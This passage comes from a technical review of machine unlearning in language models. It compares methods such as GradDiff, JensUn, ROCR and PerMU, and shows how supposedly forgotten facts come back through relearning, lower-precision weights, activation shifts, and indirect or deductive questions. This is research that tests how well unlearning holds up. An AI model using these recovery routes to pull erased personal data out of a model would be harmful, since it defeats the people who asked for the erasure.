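But the same pattern could appear even if the knowledge were gone. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel makes fantasy prose in general more probable, so a sentence can pass the filter without stating anything from the book. Jia and colleagues grouped the new sentences with the forget and retain text by topic, and 90% of the new sentences fell into groups dominated by the forget set. This shows that the sentences share a subject with the novel, but not that they state facts from it. A model that had never read the novel might also give them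 high scores. The researchers could have tested such a model, since the novel came out after Llama 3's original training ended.

A preliminary experiment with fan fiction has a similar weakness. After Llama 3 unlearned the novel, fan fiction based on it looked less forgotten the further it was from the book's text. But the researchers had also trained the model on that fan fiction and left it out of the forget set. They measured forgetting with Min-K%, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, so it was correct to detect the fan fiction.

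Jia and colleagues also considered adding their sentences to the forget set. They expect that a large and representative collection could improve unlearning, but their procedure is designed to find a few awkward cases, so training on those would be like training on the test. Developers could still use the idea of distance in evaluation, by sorting the test questions by distance from the nearest variant in the forget set and plotting leakage against it. If leakage stayed flat as distance grew, that would favour removal. If it rose, the plot would show how far the effect of the variants extends.

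### A route that no rewording closes

Suppose a developer wants the model to forget that Mara Ilves was born in Tartu, but keeps two other facts in the retain set:

- Mara Ilves was born in her sister Liis's home town.
- Liis Ilves's home town is Tartu.

The two retained facts together give the forgotten answer. A user can ask for them separately and combine the replies, so the model doesn't even have to reason. Every variant of the target fact, whether a paraphrase, a translation or a multiple-choice question, links Mara directly to Tartu. Adding more of these variants would not prevent the leak, because none trains the model against either retained fact and the retain term preserves both.

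The developer has to remove one of the two facts. Removing Liis's home town would protect Mara's birthplace but erase information about somebody who made no request. Removing the statement that compares the sisters does less harm. There may be other routes to the birthplace. If the model knows that Mara was born in the town with Estonia's oldest university, the developer must remove that statement, because the university's location is common knowledge that the model should keep. In general, the developer must remove at least one fact from every route and should choose the facts whose loss does the least harm. This adds facts to the list of targets, while augmentation only adds wordings of the facts already on it.

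If a model can deduce Mara's birthplace, that doesn't show whether unlearning removed the fact or suppressed it, because a model that had never seen the birthplace stated could deduce it in the same way. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the request. Jia and colleagues distinguish data-level unlearning, where the model should behave as if it had never trained on particular examples, from knowledge-level unlearning, where it should lose everything derivable from them. Deducing the birthplace through her sister is compatible with data-level unlearning but not with knowledge-level unlearning. If Mara Ilves doesn't want anyone to learn her birthplace from the model, she needs knowledge-level unlearning.

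UGBench's one-hop questions start from the forgotten fact and ask for something that follows from it. Deduction goes the other way, from retained facts to the forgotten one. A model could therefore fail every one-hop question and still reveal Mara's birthplace through retained facts about her sister.

### What further training brings back

Singh and colleagues tested relearning on unlearned models that had trained with five paraphrases of each history question. They fine-tuned these models either on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covers related events but not the forgotten facts. They then remeasured worst-case leakage, which had been 76% before unlearning.

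| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |

GradDiff had reduced leakage by 74 points, but unrelated training restored 49 of them. The paraphrases had helped the model pass a demanding test, but it still contained most of the facts. This is direct evidence that GradDiff and KL-Div suppressed knowledge in models that had trained on variants.

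JensUn's result is much closer to removal. Doubling its unlearning from 200 to 400 steps cut leakage from 23% to 3% after training on the retain set, while the same change hardly helped the other methods. Singh and colleagues then tried stronger attacks on JensUn. They retrained a model on the forgotten questions about two of the five historical events and tested it on the other three, where leakage was 5% after 200 retraining steps and 15% after 1,000. In another test, they took a model that had unlearned 20 questions about the Salem witch trials and retrained it on up to ten of them, which brought back at most one of the others. Storing the weights at lower precision can revive forgotten facts in models unlearned by other methods, but it did not do so with JensUn.

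All four methods used the same variants, so the variants can't explain why leakage after unrelated training ranged from 3% to 51%. KL-Div and JensUn differ mainly in the loss. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is then:

KL-Div: 2(1 − q)

JensUn: q(1 − q) log((1 + q) / q)

At the start of unlearning, q might be 0.001, which gives a gradient of about 2 for KL-Div and 0.007 for JensUn. KL-Div therefore starts with large updates, before the retain term can counteract them. Singh and colleagues use this to explain why JensUn preserves utility better. It may also help explain the relearning results, if large early updates disrupt how the model answers without changing much of what it has stored.

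GradDiff's output fits that account. After unlearning, the model often repeated a single token, and its replies won only 22% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would mean equal quality. Its leakage was probably low partly because it could not write a normal answer. Unrelated training could have restored the ability to answer and, with it, the facts.

In Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiments, by contrast, no names returned after gradient ascent on paraphrased questions. GradDiff is in the same family of methods, so paraphrases evidently don't protect these methods in every setting. The history questions were a harder test because they concerned facts from the models' original training and were scored by the worst case.

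Resistance to relearning doesn't prove removal either. Unrelated training raised RMU's leakage by only two points, but in Peleg and colleagues' experiments, RMU models revealed most of the facts once the test included indirect questions.

### Changing the concept instead of the questions

Because an attacker can always find another question format, Ye and colleagues target the concept that all the formats share. In their view, a model answering any question about Stephen King has to recognise him before it can recall anything about him. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), therefore changes that recognition step.

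ROCR edits one early layer of the model, at a point where the model has read a name and begins to add what it knows about the person. To redirect Mara Ilves to another novelist, Jaan Kross, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Run five sentences containing "Mara Ilves" through the model and average the layer's activations at the last token of her name. This gives a vector k, which serves as a signature of the name.
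2. Record the layer's output state for both names. The difference between the two states is a vector d, which would make the model treat Ilves as Kross.
3. Change the layer's weights W so that the signature k produces the extra shift d, while ordinary text produces almost the same output as before.

The published solution for the third step simplifies to:

new output = Wx + d × (x · Pk) / (1 + k · Pk)

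Here x is the activation for whatever the model is reading, and the dot measures the overlap between two vectors. P removes the directions that ordinary text uses, which Ye and colleagues estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The more an input resembles the signature of Mara Ilves's name, the further the edit moves the output towards Jaan Kross. The edit is called "rank-one" because it can only move outputs along the single direction d.

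The edit needs no forget set and no training. It took 21 seconds per person, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. On Llama 3, it beat NPO in all four formats of the ORT benchmark, for both forgetting and retention. These are the relative falls in the probability of the correct answer:

| Question type | Facts to forget: ROCR | Facts to forget: NPO | Facts to keep: ROCR | Facts to keep: NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
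| Direct question | 71% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 60% | 53% | 8% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 24% | 20% | 3% | 7% |
| Spelled-out answer | 29% | 17% | 2% | 5% |

ROCR makes the results less dependent on question format, but they still depend on it heavily. On multiple-choice questions, the edited model gave the correct letter a probability of 54%, down from 71%. On Mistral, the probability fell from 68% to 55%. If the model no longer recognised the person, the options should not have helped it so much. The redirected identity may often match none of the options, so the model falls back on what remains of the original identity.

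Redirecting one person's name to another also replaces forgotten facts with false ones. Ye and colleagues redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump and asked where King's family settled when he was 11. The model answered Queens, New York, and added that King was "later known as Donald Trump". They regard such fluent answers as a strength. For a private person who asked for her data to be erased, a model that presents somebody else's details as hers could be worse than one that answers "I don't know". Redirecting the name to random noise or to a refusal also worked well in their tests, though results with the refusal varied more across formats.

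The edit applies to a person rather than to individual facts, so it can't remove Mara Ilves's birthplace while keeping her national prize. It also depends on the person's name. "Which novelist was born in Tartu?" doesn't contain the name, so the layer has no signature to detect, and the model may still reply "Mara Ilves". An indirect description, or her name in Cyrillic letters, might also fail to trigger the edit. The ORT benchmark has no reversed or indirect questions, and Ye and colleagues did not test whether further training undoes the edit.

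Wang and colleagues try to make unlearning reach beyond particular wordings by changing the training target. Their method, PerMU, adds random noise to the words in a question that the model is most sensitive to, often names. With noise added to "Mara Ilves", the model can't recall anything about her and predicts the next word from grammar and context. PerMU subtracts a tenth of the model's normal prediction from this one, then trains the model to give the result when it reads the clean question. Because the normal prediction includes every likely form of the answer, the subtraction makes both "Tartu" and related words less likely.

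On the 5% version of TOFU, a model unlearned with PerMU still gave the correct answer a probability of 39% on the original questions and 32% on rephrased ones. The lowest figures among the 13 other methods were 79% and 53%, and a model not trained on the facts gave 15% and 12%. On the one-hop questions put to the DeepSeek model, however, the probability after PerMU was 55%, about the same as after NPO and RMU.

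### Held-out questions that training did reach

A language model learns from a finite number of sentences and can then answer questions that nobody has written before. Forgetting might generalise in the same way, so the endless number of possible formats does not prove that augmentation only pushes leakage to untried questions. Experiments are needed to show whether forgetting does generalise.

In some cases augmentation did remove knowledge. Unlearning in English, Russian and Chinese removed most of what Xiang and colleagues' model could answer in German and Turkish, though some other language combinations carried over much less. Yoon and colleagues found that models unlearned on paraphrases eventually failed to supply a name even when given the start of the answer, a prompt that was not part of the training. JensUn models revealed nothing when Peleg and colleagues described the Challenger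 disaster without naming it. A model that had only learned to refuse the trained questions should have revealed the knowledge in all three tests.

These results count against narrow suppression, but a model can also learn to withhold a fact from a very wide range of questions. Xiang and colleagues, for example, shifted their unlearned models' activations and recovered facts that the models no longer gave. Suppression this wide may protect Mara Ilves well enough if people can only question the model through a website. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model or alter its activations to recover a fact that survives inside it.
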